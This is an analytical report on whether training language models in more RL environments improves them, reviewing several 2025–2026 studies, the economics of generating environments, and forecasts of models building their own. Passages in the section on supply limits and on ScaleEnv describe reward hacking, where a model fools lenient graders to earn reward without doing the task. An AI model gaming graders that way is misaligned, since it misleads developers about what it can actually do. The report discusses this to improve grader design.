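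Each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model. Training starts with the easiest problems, such as sorting three numbers. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the hardest level so far and got 90% of them right, the program adds a harder level. It draws new problems from the four most recent levels, so the model gets many of them right on some attempts and wrong on others. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the range of difficulty instead, the model either mastered the whole range and stopped learning or spent most of its attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty.

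The main test used 50 environments held out from training, with 50 problems from each. The other 350 supplied four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and the larger two had 16 and 256 environments. Four models, one with seven billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion, trained on each set with otherwise identical settings.

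All four models did better on the held-out environments each time the training set grew. Zeng and colleagues show the scores only as training curves and don't state the size of the gains. The direction is still informative, because a shortage of problems can't explain why the model that practised only multiplication fell behind. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so that model always had new and harder multiplication to do.

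Runs with identical settings can differ in FLOP because the training procedure discards any problem on which all 16 attempts earn the same score, then generates more until the batch is full. The experiment also tested only one sequence of environment sets. The model might have learned more from a different starting environment than it did from multiplication, and the curve would then have looked flatter.

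Judging by their names, the held-out environments are also fairly similar to the training ones. The test includes a puzzle called CountdownClose, and the set of 256 includes CountdownEqual. Another test puzzle appears to involve finding a network's minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point), and a training puzzle appears to involve counting such trees. A larger training set is more likely to contain a puzzle similar to each test puzzle. Part of the gain may therefore come from covering one family of puzzles more thoroughly, which is a weaker result than adapting to a new kind of software.

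### What 400 environments did for a saturated model

Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on six public benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been trained with RL on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, which took more than 20,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour).

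| Further training | GPU hours | Average gain on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 400 environments with adaptive difficulty | about 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| More of the original RL | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The run with new environments used less than a third as much compute as the other run but improved the model seven times as much, or about 22 times as much per GPU hour. A forecast based on compute alone would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order.

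The comparison doesn't show how much of that came from the number of environments. The new problems were also unfamiliar to a model that had learned what it could from the old ones, and their difficulty kept adjusting. Adjusting the difficulty helps by itself, since models trained on the 256 environments with a fixed difficulty range consistently did worse than models trained with the adaptive rule. To isolate the effect of the number, Zeng and colleagues would have had to continue training the same saturated model on 16 adaptive environments and measure it on the same six tests.

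Another of their comparisons controls compute better. They trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had not yet had any RL for reasoning, for the same number of steps on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It did better on coding and logic, for which a mathematics collection gives no direct practice, and about equally well on AIME, a mathematics competition. Two points is a plausible benefit from broader material at equal compute in a model this small, but here too the two training sets differed in difficulty as well as breadth.

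### Spreading 20,000 problems over four environments

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the number of problems from the number of environments. The researchers, mainly from Meta's FAIR laboratory, first trained Qwen3-8B Base, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on either 25,000 or 81,000 real problems from coding contests. Its scores levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought little further improvement.

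A larger model then wrote new problems, using snippets of existing code for inspiration. Adding 20,000 of these to the 25,000 real ones, without increasing the total amount of training, gave better results on most coding measures than the 81,000 real problems did. The new problems differed in form from the real ones, so the smaller set was more varied. A contest problem describes what a program should do, while a generated one gives a short description and some example inputs and outputs, and the model being trained has to write a function that also works on hidden examples.

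Sancaktar and colleagues call this form induction, and they built three more environments around the same sort of Python function:

- **Abduction.** The model sees a function and an output, and must find an input that produces it.
- **Deduction.** The model sees a function and an input, and must predict the output.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees a function and a test of it, and must find a valid input that makes the test fail.

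The most direct test of the number of environments compared a model trained on 20,000 induction problems with one trained on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The four-environment model did better on two mathematics tests, Math500 and AIME 2024, although neither model trained on mathematics problems. On new coding problems it was slightly less likely to be right on a single attempt but more likely to be right at least once in ten attempts. The induction-only model got better at easy coding problems but worse at medium ones, a fault the four-environment model avoided. A Llama model of the same size showed a similar pattern, scoring higher in mathematics after training on 20,000 generated problems across the four environments than after training on 25,000 real coding problems. As in the RLVE study, the paper plots the scores as curves and does not state the size of the gains.

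The result fits the view that variety helps at a fixed amount of training, but the gain in mathematics may have come from the deduction environment alone. Predicting what a function will return requires working through a calculation step by step, as a mathematics problem does, and only the four-environment run included that kind of practice. If training on 20,000 deduction problems alone had produced the same gain, the number of environments would not explain it. Sancaktar and colleagues compared the mixture with induction alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of deduction.

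They also found that difficulty can matter a good deal when the number of problems stays the same. They trained on sets of 3,036 problems, grouped by how often a test model solved them. Easy problems had pass rates of 81–91%, medium ones 41–59% and hard ones 5–16%. Easy problems raised scores quickly, but mostly on other easy problems. Hard ones gave so few successes that learning was slow. Medium problems gave the best balance, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO. Two collections with equal numbers of environments could therefore produce quite different gains because the difficulty of one suits the model better.

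### When more environments made a model worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, got a much less favourable result with environments that show the model pictures. They collected 200 of them from earlier work, including mazes, card games, circuit diagrams and board puzzles. Some need only one answer. Others take many turns, for example to find a key, unlock a door and walk to the exit. They held out 30 and trained on sets drawn from the rest, beginning with Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that accepts images.

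In the main version, every run had the same budget of 7,680 training samples. A model trained on 20 environments got 384 samples from each, and a model trained on all 170 got about 45. Success did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and at some sizes it fell. Having fewer samples per environment might be enough to explain this, because 45 may be too few to learn a new game.

Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another version in which each environment contributed 256 samples, so the total number of samples grew with the number of environments. This should have favoured the larger sets, which got more compute in total and as many samples per environment. Held-out success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the 160-environment run used about 41,000 samples and the 60-environment run about 15,000.

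The success rate also fell on familiar environments, from a peak of 66.3% with 40 training environments to 42.1% with 160. Each environment supplied 256 samples regardless of how many others were in the set, so adding environments made the same amount of practice on each one less effective.

### How environments interfere with each other

If training on one game raises a weight in the model and training on another lowers it, practice on one undoes some of the practice on the other. Researchers measure this conflict by computing the cosine similarity between the two games' gradients, which are the weight changes that training on each game would make. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

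Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each environment with identical game logic, one that showed the model a picture and one that described the picture in text. Pairs of picture environments had more extreme similarities than pairs of text environments, and several were strongly negative. The pictures therefore seem to add conflict beyond what comes from the rules of the games, perhaps because the model has to learn to read each kind of image at the same time as the rules.

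They also trained separate models on six of the environments and compared them with one model trained on all six together.

| Version | Average of six separate models | One model trained on all six | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | −1.3% |
| Pictures | 48.4% | 43.2% | −10.7% |

Mixing lowered the average score by 0.9 percentage points in text and 5.2 in pictures. Almost half of the loss in pictures came from one of the six environments, a small Sudoku puzzle, where the score fell from 72.9% to 59.1%.

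These numbers may also make mixing environments look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues state that all their runs used the same total of 7,680 samples. If that applies here, the mixed model had 1,280 samples per environment, while each separate model had 7,680 for its one environment. In that case, one text model nearly matched six specialists with a sixth of their combined training, and some of the loss in pictures may come from too little training in each environment.

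Training a model on one environment also often improved its performance on others. Practice at rotating a grid of numbers raised the picture model's success at reading a grid in a spiral by 27.0 points, slightly more than practice at the spiral task itself did (24.7). Only nine of 30 such tests with pictures showed a loss, the largest being 2.9 points. The text version had six losses out of 30, the largest being 5.5 points. Results from training on one environment at a time therefore do little to predict the trouble that Zhu and colleagues had with 160.

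### A chosen thirty against the full set

If some environments conflict and others duplicate each other, a developer could do better by choosing among them. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to list the skills each environment requires. They then added environments one at a time, favouring those that required new skills and avoiding those that nearly duplicated environments already in the set or had gradients opposing theirs. Thirty environments were enough to cover all the main skills.

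They compared the chosen 30 with 30 picked at random from across the pool's categories, and with all 170. The scores below are for the four-billion-parameter model on the held-out environments. The single-answer column shows the percentage solved, and the many-turn column shows a score scaled to 100.

| Training set | Samples | Single-answer | Many-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
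| 30 at random | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Chosen 30 | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| All 170, larger budget | 43,520 | 20.5 | 9.8 |

The models trained on the random 30 environments and the full 170 performed about equally well. They are the closest comparison in this literature to the two developers who spend equal FLOP on different numbers of environments. Results were also similar for a model with eight billion parameters, which scored slightly higher on single answers with the random 30 (20.8 against 19.6) and higher over many turns with the full set (12.5 against 9.5). At this scale, having nearly six times as many environments made no clear difference.

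The choice of environments did matter. The chosen 30 beat the full set at equal compute, and the full set did not overtake them even with 5.7 times as many samples. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the rule against opposing gradients, the procedure picked 34 environments, and the many-turn score fell to 6.8, below that of the untrained model. The same selection also worked for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, without new measurements of that model's behaviour.

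The two halves of the study are hard to reconcile, though. Zhu and colleagues say all their held-out results use the same 30 environments. Yet an ordinary set of 60 reached 36.4% in the growing-budget experiment, while the carefully chosen 30 reached 21.0% on single answers and 12.2% over many turns. The 60 had twice as many samples, but judging by the table, even a much larger increase adds only a few points. Perhaps the two experiments used different scoring. Until someone explains the gap, the shape of the scaling curve is more trustworthy than its height. Zhu and colleagues also don't report comparing the two sets in one experiment.

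None of the runs improved the model's general ability with images by much. On three public tests of visual reasoning, training on all 170 environments changed the model's scores by no more than a point, and training on the chosen 30 changed them by less than two points.

### More variety in examples to imitate

Some of the largest environment counts come from experiments that didn't use RL. Fang and colleagues at Alibaba collected more than 30,000 software functions and grouped related ones into simulated applications, each with its own database. A large Qwen3 model worked through tasks in these applications with a simulated user. The researchers kept the transcripts in which the model reached the right result and fine-tuned smaller models to imitate them.

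Their 30-billion-parameter model, which uses about three billion parameters for each token, scored as follows on ACEBench, a test of tool use:

| Environments | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.2 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 environments, each doubling added about 1.7 points on average, and scores were still rising at 10,000. But Fang and colleagues don't report holding the amount of training data constant. If each environment supplied a similar number of transcripts, the model trained on 10,000 environments imitated ten times as many transcripts as the one trained on 1,000, and the curve reflects the effects of both variety and quantity. It is also unclear what the chart counts as an environment, because the paper reports just over 1,000 application groups and calls each one an environment, while the chart goes up to 10,000.

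*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did hold the number of examples constant. It compared 95 sources of tasks, such as repaired software bugs and questions from a help forum for computer users, by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples from each. A stronger model had supplied the examples, so this too was imitation. All the tasks ran through the same command-line setup, so the study varied the kind of task more than the environment.

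The choice of source alone changed the score on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified by up to 30 points. Raoof and colleagues then ranked the 95 sources and divided the same 10,000 examples among the best few. Mixtures of the top four or eight did best across three tests, because the single best source mainly helped with software bugs. Most of the other sources had scored too low to be worth including.

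The best number of sources also seemed to depend on the amount of training. When Raoof and colleagues built larger sets, of up to 100,000 examples, taking more from the same top sources brought diminishing returns, so they added sources. This is what one would expect from Erdil and colleagues' argument about complementary inputs, since a small run can't make use of much variety and a large run uses up a narrow collection.

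Imitation may also respond to variety differently from RL. Du and colleagues found that training a model to imitate correct solutions in generated environments taught it narrower skills than RL in the same environments. The Alibaba curve and the 95 sources are therefore indirect evidence about what extra environments would add to an RL run.

### Why the results differ

The sharpest conflict is between RLVE, where scores rose up to 256 environments, and the picture experiments, where they fell after about 60. Adaptive difficulty may well explain the difference. Every RLVE environment begins with problems a small model can solve, whereas the untrained picture model solved only 13.8% of the held-out single-answer tasks, and a task that no attempt solves produces no learning. Zhu and colleagues tested RLVE's difficulty rule on their chosen 30 environments, where it raised held-out scores only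 from 21.0 to 21.2 on single-answer tasks and from 12.2 to 13.7 on multi-turn tasks. They did not try it on the full set, where it might have helped more.

The images are a more likely explanation. When the untrained model received a text description along with each image, its success on the held-out single-answer tasks rose from 13.8% to 30.6%. Its main difficulty was seeing what was on the board, and another hundred games with different graphics would give it more visual styles to learn and little practice at each. When the six environments were presented as text, mixing them lowered performance by only 0.9 points, which is consistent with the steady gains in RLVE.

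If this is right, the falling curve is more of a concern for computer-use environments, where a model works from screenshots of many different programs, than for coding or office tasks that reach the model as text. Interference would also be less of a problem for models that already read screens well. Nobody has tested this with a leading model, and the largest model in the RL experiments that isolate the number or choice of environments had eight billion parameters.

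With equal amounts of training, going from one environment or source to several helped in every study that tried it, while going from dozens to hundreds helped in one study but not in another. None of these experiments tested whether a thousand environments would produce a much better model than ten for the same FLOP.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | What varied | Was compute fixed? | Result |
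|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | 1, 4, 16 or 256 puzzle environments | Same settings, FLOP only roughly equal | Held-out accuracy rose with each larger set |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 400 new environments or more of the old RL | No: 1,100 against 3,600 GPU hours | +3.37 against +0.49 points |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 8 billion | 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems | Compared at equal training steps | Early plateau in both |
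| Sancaktar and colleagues | 8 billion | 20,000 problems in one environment or four | Yes, by number of problems | Four did better on mathematics |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 billion | Growing sets of picture environments | Yes: 7,680 samples | No steady rise |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 billion | Up to 160 picture environments | No: 256 samples for each | Held-out peak of 36.4% at 60, then 23.6% at 160 |
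| Zhu and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | 30 random, 30 chosen or all 170 | Yes: 7,680 samples | Random and full sets about level, chosen set ahead |
| Fang and colleagues (imitation) | 30 billion | 0 to 10,000 simulated applications | Not reported | Score rose from 67.2 to 75.7 |
| Raoof and colleagues (imitation) | 8 billion | Number of task sources in the mixture | Yes: 10,000 examples | Best with four to eight sources |

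## How fast the supply of environments could grow

If training on a thousand environments produces a better model than training on ten, it matters how quickly developers can add environments. When people write environments by hand, the supply grows with the hours that companies pay for, so it rises gradually from one model to the next. Software could supply ten times as many environments for the next model as for the last one, even if both training runs used the same number of FLOPs.

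A hypothetical supplier whose 100 staff each finish four good tasks a week would deliver about 20,000 a year, and would need 1,000 staff to deliver 200,000. A model that used 30,000 tokens per task would write those 200,000 tasks with six billion tokens. A model the size of DeepSeek's, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to do this, at two operations per active parameter for each token. R1-Zero's RL phase used more than a thousand times as much. Even at three million tokens per task, writing the tasks would add only about 7% to that phase's computation. A FLOP count might therefore barely change when the number of environments rose tenfold, even if it included the computation spent on writing them.

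The example assumes that every task is usable, which is far from true of either source.

### What limits hand-built supply

Barber and Denain's interviewees say their supply is limited by the need to check quality, manage contractors and fix graders that models can fool. Hiring more people doesn't remove these limits, because twice as many writers produce twice as many tasks to review, and a reviewer needs much of the writer's expertise. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt expects a scale-up that relies mainly on human labour to take some time. He also expects people to build environments in batches, so that one piece of work yields many similar ones. Batches would raise the number of environments faster than their variety.

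Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, further reduces the supply of usable environments. RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, so an environment with a grader that the model can fool teaches the model to fool it, which is worse than having no environment. The flaw may also stay hidden until a more capable model finds it, so the number of usable environments can shrink as models improve.

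A large collection can contain very few environments that suit a leading model. For *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), Fan, Yu and colleagues at Tencent gathered 47,678 public command-line environments and kept 127, or about one in 375. Each had to have a working reference solution and pass a quality review. Claude Opus 5 also had to fail at least half of eight attempts and take at least 30 turns on average. Many of the rejected environments may have worked well and just been too easy, but the researchers also found instructions that didn't match the tests and environments that didn't run properly.

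### How software builds an environment

Most generators follow a similar sequence. The one in *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the name of a field, such as "job seeking".

1. Propose. A language model lists the tools that the setting needs, such as searching for jobs, uploading a résumé and submitting an application. It also records which steps must come first.
2. Build. The model works out which database tables the tools require and writes the code. Another model writes tests, and a third repairs the code until the tools change the database correctly and reject invalid requests.
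3. Check solvability. The generator writes a short program that uses several tools to accomplish something, fills the database with the records it needs, and runs it. Only then does a model write the request that this program fulfils, so every task has at least one working solution.
4. Test the grader. In ScaleEnv, the grader compares the database at the end of an attempt with the database that the reference solution produces. Prices and times must match exactly, comments only in meaning, and the grader ignores randomly generated identification numbers.
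5. Discard. The generator repairs or drops whatever fails.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, Apple, 2026) describes a useful check for the fourth step. Its generator, SynthAPI, keeps a task only if the grader rejects the starting database and accepts the one that the reference solution leaves behind. This catches graders that pass everything or nothing.

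Testing that a grader rejects the starting database and accepts the reference solution doesn't catch a grader that is too lenient. Suppose the task is to buy a red mug and the grader checks only that a new order exists. The grader would pass this test, but it would also accept an order for a blue mug. To find this fault, the developer has to try wrong solutions on purpose or watch what models do in training. ScaleEnv's comparison of whole databases is stricter, but it may reject a good solution that differs from the reference.

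In ScaleEnv, checking solvability by running the tools more than tripled the gain from training. Tu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on environments built with this check and, separately, on environments built without it. The average score on the three parts of τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, was 30.1 before training, 32.5 with the unchecked environments and 38.5 with the checked ones. Replacing the rule-based grader with a language model that judged each attempt lowered the score from 38.5 to 36.5. Tu and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking, though they don't report measuring how often it happened.

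### Yield and cost

*AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of $4.12 per generated environment, compared with at least $200 for a typical hand-written task. The researchers started from 100 themes and ended up with 65 environments that passed three checks. A simple agent had to run in each environment without crashing, its level generator had to produce valid levels, and a weaker model could not consistently outscore a stronger one, since that would suggest nearly random rewards. The researchers then chose 36 for variety and suitable difficulty. If the $4.12 is an average over all 100 attempts, each environment that passed cost about $6.30.

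These are small games of about 470 lines of code, with six actions on average, so their price is little guide to the cost of building a copy of Slack. Some have odd rules, such as poison that restores health, so that an agent has to find out what its actions do. AutoEnv can also present one set of rules through several descriptions or images, which raises the number of environments without adding new rules. Its test of learning changed agents' prompts and code rather than model weights, so it did not measure what the environments would add through RL.

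A second system, Envs-FORGE (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), rewrites existing command-line tasks. It first runs each original task with the model that will be trained, to estimate the model's pass rate. It then makes the task harder, easier or merely different, aiming for a pass rate of 50%. A language model rewrites the instructions, data files, reference solution, tests and software setup together, and the system accepts the result if the solution passes the new tests.

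Wu and colleagues compared this with three fixed ways of prompting a model to write tasks. They ran each method until it had produced 100 accepted environments, then used those environments to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with RL. The last column shows the gain over the original model on one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

| Method | Built | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Tokens per accepted environment | Gain in points |
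|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 210 | 100 | 47.6% | 24,431 | +3.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 194 | 100 | 51.5% | 22,723 | +5.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | 195 | 100 | 51.3% | 25,177 | +6.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 203 | 100 | 49.3% | 28,811 | +9.2 |

Each method used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens in total, and about half of the environments it built were usable. The total for Envs-FORGE may be slightly too high, because the tokens it read and wrote add up to 400,000 fewer. With the lower total, it would have used about 24,800 tokens per environment, much like the others.

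Methods that delivered the same number of environments at nearly the same cost varied almost threefold in the gain they produced. Envs-FORGE also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7 points, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 for the fixed methods.

At $15 per million tokens, the rate Erdil and colleagues assumed, writing one accepted environment costs about $0.43. Testing its difficulty with eight rollouts costs $0.80–8, at Greenblatt's figure of $0.10–1 per rollout. Once models write the environments, most of the expense may go into testing them.

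*ToolSpace* (2026) reduces the work of building environments by grouping related tools into 804 environments and creating a database only where the tools depend on stored records. For tools such as web search, it replays saved results. Replay works only when the agent makes a call that matches a saved one, so it is better suited to recording examples than to RL, in which a model tries things that nobody anticipated.

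### What generated environments add

Tu and colleagues built 16 fields with about 50 tools each and trained two Qwen3 models on them with RL. Across seven outside tests in fields not used in training, the eight-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 points on average and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 5.4. With the number of tasks held at 1,024, scores on new fields rose each time they doubled the number of training fields, from two up to 16.

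Most of the benefit seems to have come from the first four fields. On VitaBench, which simulates everyday services such as food delivery, the smaller model averaged 9.8 before training. Training on two different sets of four fields (both including job seeking) raised that to 13.8 and 13.3, and training on all 16 raised it to 15.0. If the 16-field model was also trained on 1,024 tasks, four fields account for about 70% of the gain. Tu and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of tasks, but they didn't vary the number of tasks, so their experiment can't compare the two.

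Szot and colleagues varied the number of both apps and tasks. Their generator wrote 64 simulated apps with 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks, or about 7,200 tasks per app. Some tasks repeat a request with different data in the app. The researchers trained 849 models on different mixtures. With larger amounts of data, adding apps and varying their databases improved results on outside tests more than adding tasks did.

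They also fitted a formula that predicts the outside score from the mixture of apps, tasks and databases. They left the quarter of runs with the most training compute out of the fit, then used the formula to predict those runs, some of which used 16 times as much FLOP as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.029 on a normalised score, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. This is good evidence that including the composition of the training environments improves forecasts of capability. However, the models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because RL for every mixture would have cost too much, so the same formula might not hold for RL.

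Whether generators produce new environments or mostly new tasks depends partly on how "environment" is defined. Zhang, Kong and colleagues, who proposed the test for what counts as a new environment, classify EnvScaler as environment scaling. But *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, groups it with methods that mainly multiply tasks and situations within one kind of environment.

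### Combining and hardening existing environments

Generating environments one at a time takes new work for each one. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to avoid this by combining existing environments. If one puzzle produces a list of numbers and another takes such a list as input, a program can chain them and check the final answer automatically. The model may have to work through the chain in order or, in a harder version, work out the order of the shuffled steps from the starting list and the final answer. The method made tens of thousands of combinations from 300 puzzles.

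The gains were small but consistent. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 48.2 on outside tests of coding, mathematics, logic, instruction following and long documents. RL on the 300 separate puzzles raised this to 48.8, and RL on combinations of them raised it to 51.3, with the same number of training problems and steps. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored slightly higher after RL on combinations of just 50 puzzles (50.8) than after RL on 300 separate ones (50.4). But combined puzzles lead to longer answers, so equal steps may not use equal FLOP. All of these tasks also require only a written answer, so the results don't yet show whether the method helps an agent operate software.

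Fan and colleagues' method makes existing environments harder over successive generations. A group of AI agents edits an environment by lengthening the work, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. The edited version is kept if a reference solution passes, an empty solution fails, and a quality review finds no fault. Starting from 500 environments (the 127 public ones plus newly generated ones), the researchers repeated the process for up to 15 generations. With the larger kinds of edit, the pass rates of Claude Opus 5 and two other leading models eventually fell to zero.

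A smaller model would learn nothing at first from an environment that hard, so a scheduler starts each line with its easiest version and moves on once the model succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. After 200 steps of RL, Qwen models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters gained 14.4 and 18.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Fan and colleagues also tried two other ways of making hard environments, using the same number of environments and the same builder, Claude Opus 5.

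| Method | 27-billion model, best score | 35-billion model, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Merging environments that the model failed | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing new ones around the model's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Hardening environments over generations | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Each score is the best among checkpoints that the researchers tested on Terminal-Bench itself every ten steps, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. That still makes it hard to explain a gap of about nine points or more. A developer could make a change like this between two models without adding any environments or much compute.

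Learned simulators such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* remove the need to build software. In that system, one language model simulates seven kinds of setting, including Android phones, websites and command lines, and agents trained in its simulations improved on two tests. However, *EnvScaler* (2026) describes simulators as producing false and inconsistent output and keeping no lasting record of the state. A simulated shop might accept an order and later have no record of it, and an agent trained there may learn not to rely on what it sees. Simulators also run a language model at every step of every rollout, so they use more FLOP as training grows.

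### When models could build their own environments

In nearly all of these experiments, a strong model built environments for a weaker one. Claude Opus 5 built them for Qwen models, and Apple's researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to build them for models that included some with nine billion parameters or fewer. A leading laboratory has no model stronger than its best one, so the largest jump in supply would require that model to build environments that are hard for itself.

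Greenblatt estimated in 2025 when this might happen. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a good new class of environments, so a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours, measured at 80% reliability instead of METR's usual 50%. He expected models to reach that in "maybe like 3 years", or around 2028, with people still offering suggestions.

Time horizons have grown faster than he expected. METR's longest measured 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

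24 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 7.7, which is 2.95 doublings

2.95 × 4.2 months ≈ 12 months after May 2026

That puts the 24-hour mark in mid-2027, about a year earlier than Greenblatt estimates. The date depends considerably on the assumptions, so the table adds the two other doubling times reported for METR's horizons and a stricter requirement of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Doubling time | 24 hours | 40 hours |
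|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (2024–2025 pace) | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 4.2 months | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 7 months (earlier pace) | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 |

The table understates the uncertainty. The 3.1 hours comes from a single measurement, newer models have been released since, and the 24-hour requirement was a guess. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it may need longer tasks to confirm that a model has passed 24 hours. Its tasks also have clear goals that a program can score, but much of the work on an environment is noticing that a goal is vague or a grader too lenient. Greenblatt himself expects models to do better on tasks that are easy to check than in real use.

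On the other hand, a laboratory may not need 80% reliability. Envs-FORGE and competing methods discarded about half of the environments they built and still produced a useful set at low cost. The longest task horizon METR had measured at 50% reliability was at least 16 hours in May 2026, and at the same doubling time it would have passed 24 hours within three months. A model that fails half the time is good enough if cheap checks catch the failures, but those checks must also catch lenient graders, and the published checks are weakest at that.

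Building a hard task is also easier than solving it, because the builder can start from the answer. ScaleEnv writes a task's solution before it writes the request. Claude Opus 5 helped produce environments that it could not solve in eight attempts. Fan and colleagues plan to report experiments in which one model builds the environments and learns from them.

Greenblatt expects the supply of environments to grow over several generations of models rather than jump at a sudden threshold, because models will help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone. He thinks progress could speed up as better models build better environments, which in turn train better models, but he doubts that this feedback would noticeably change the overall pace.

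The published generators are consistent with a gradual shift. Models already write nearly all of the code, while people design the sequence of steps and decide what to check. Apple's researchers chose the eight categories of app by hand. Tencent's researchers had people review accepted environments during development and turn each missed fault into a new rule. This work produces a method that can be used for many environments, so its benefits can arrive all at once. A laboratory could spend a year perfecting such a method, then apply it to its whole collection before its next model.

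## Ways to measure the environments behind a model

A laboratory that applies a new generator to its whole collection could multiply its environments between one model and the next, and forecasters can't account for that without a way to measure the collection. Developers publish little that would help. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek credits the scale, diversity and verifiability of its synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. It describes how it built them but doesn't give the number of tasks or environments. DeepSeek means that the gains didn't come from new training algorithms, since it used standard ones. But it doesn't separate the effect of environments from that of compute, and its charts show scores rising as RL steps accumulate.

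To be as useful for planning as compute, a measure of environments would need to be known before training, be auditable, be comparable between companies, and track capability. The candidates are the number of environments, the number of tasks, the time people would need to do the tasks, the money spent, the variety of the collection, and the compute that would have produced the same improvement. Different measures can rank the same two collections in opposite orders.

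### Two collections at the same price

Suppose a developer can choose between two hypothetical portfolios. Portfolio A has 100,000 tasks in 10 environments. Each task would take a person 15 minutes and costs $200. Portfolio B has 10,000 tasks in 1,000 environments. Each task would take a person four hours and costs $2,000.

The developer plans to use the same number of FLOP whether it trains on A or B. If the model writes 800 tokens for each minute the task would take a person, as in DeepSeek's mathematics training, an attempt takes 12,000 tokens in A and 192,000 in B.

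A: 100,000 tasks × 64 attempts × 12,000 tokens = 76.8 billion tokens

B: 10,000 tasks × 40 attempts × 192,000 tokens = 76.8 billion tokens

For a model of DeepSeek's size, either run comes to about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Measure | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | Equal |
| Spending | $20 million | $20 million | Equal |
| Tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 | A, 10 to 1 |
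| Rollouts | 6.4 million | 400,000 | A, 16 to 1 |
| Environments | 10 | 1,000 | B, 100 to 1 |
| Human task-time | 25,000 hours | 40,000 hours | B, 1.6 to 1 |

A forecaster who knew only the FLOP and spending for A and B would expect the same gain from both. Including the number of tasks would favour A, and including the number of environments would favour B by a much wider margin.

### Number of environments

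Only a developer and its suppliers can count a private collection of environments, but several developers of open models have published figures. DeepSeek did so in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory Z.ai in *GLM-5* (2026), and the electronics company Xiaomi in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives a figure for Nemotron 3 Super, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA.

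| Source | Published figure | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 environments | A synthetic application with its own data and tools |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Tens of thousands of environments | One software issue in its repository |
| *GLM-5* | More than 10,000 environments | One software issue in its repository |
| *GLM-5* | Thousands of terminal environments | One command-line task in its own container |
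| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | 90,000 code-agent tasks | One task |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 21 environment configurations | A setup for a kind of work, such as mathematics or tool use |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Millions of sandboxes at once | One running copy of an environment |

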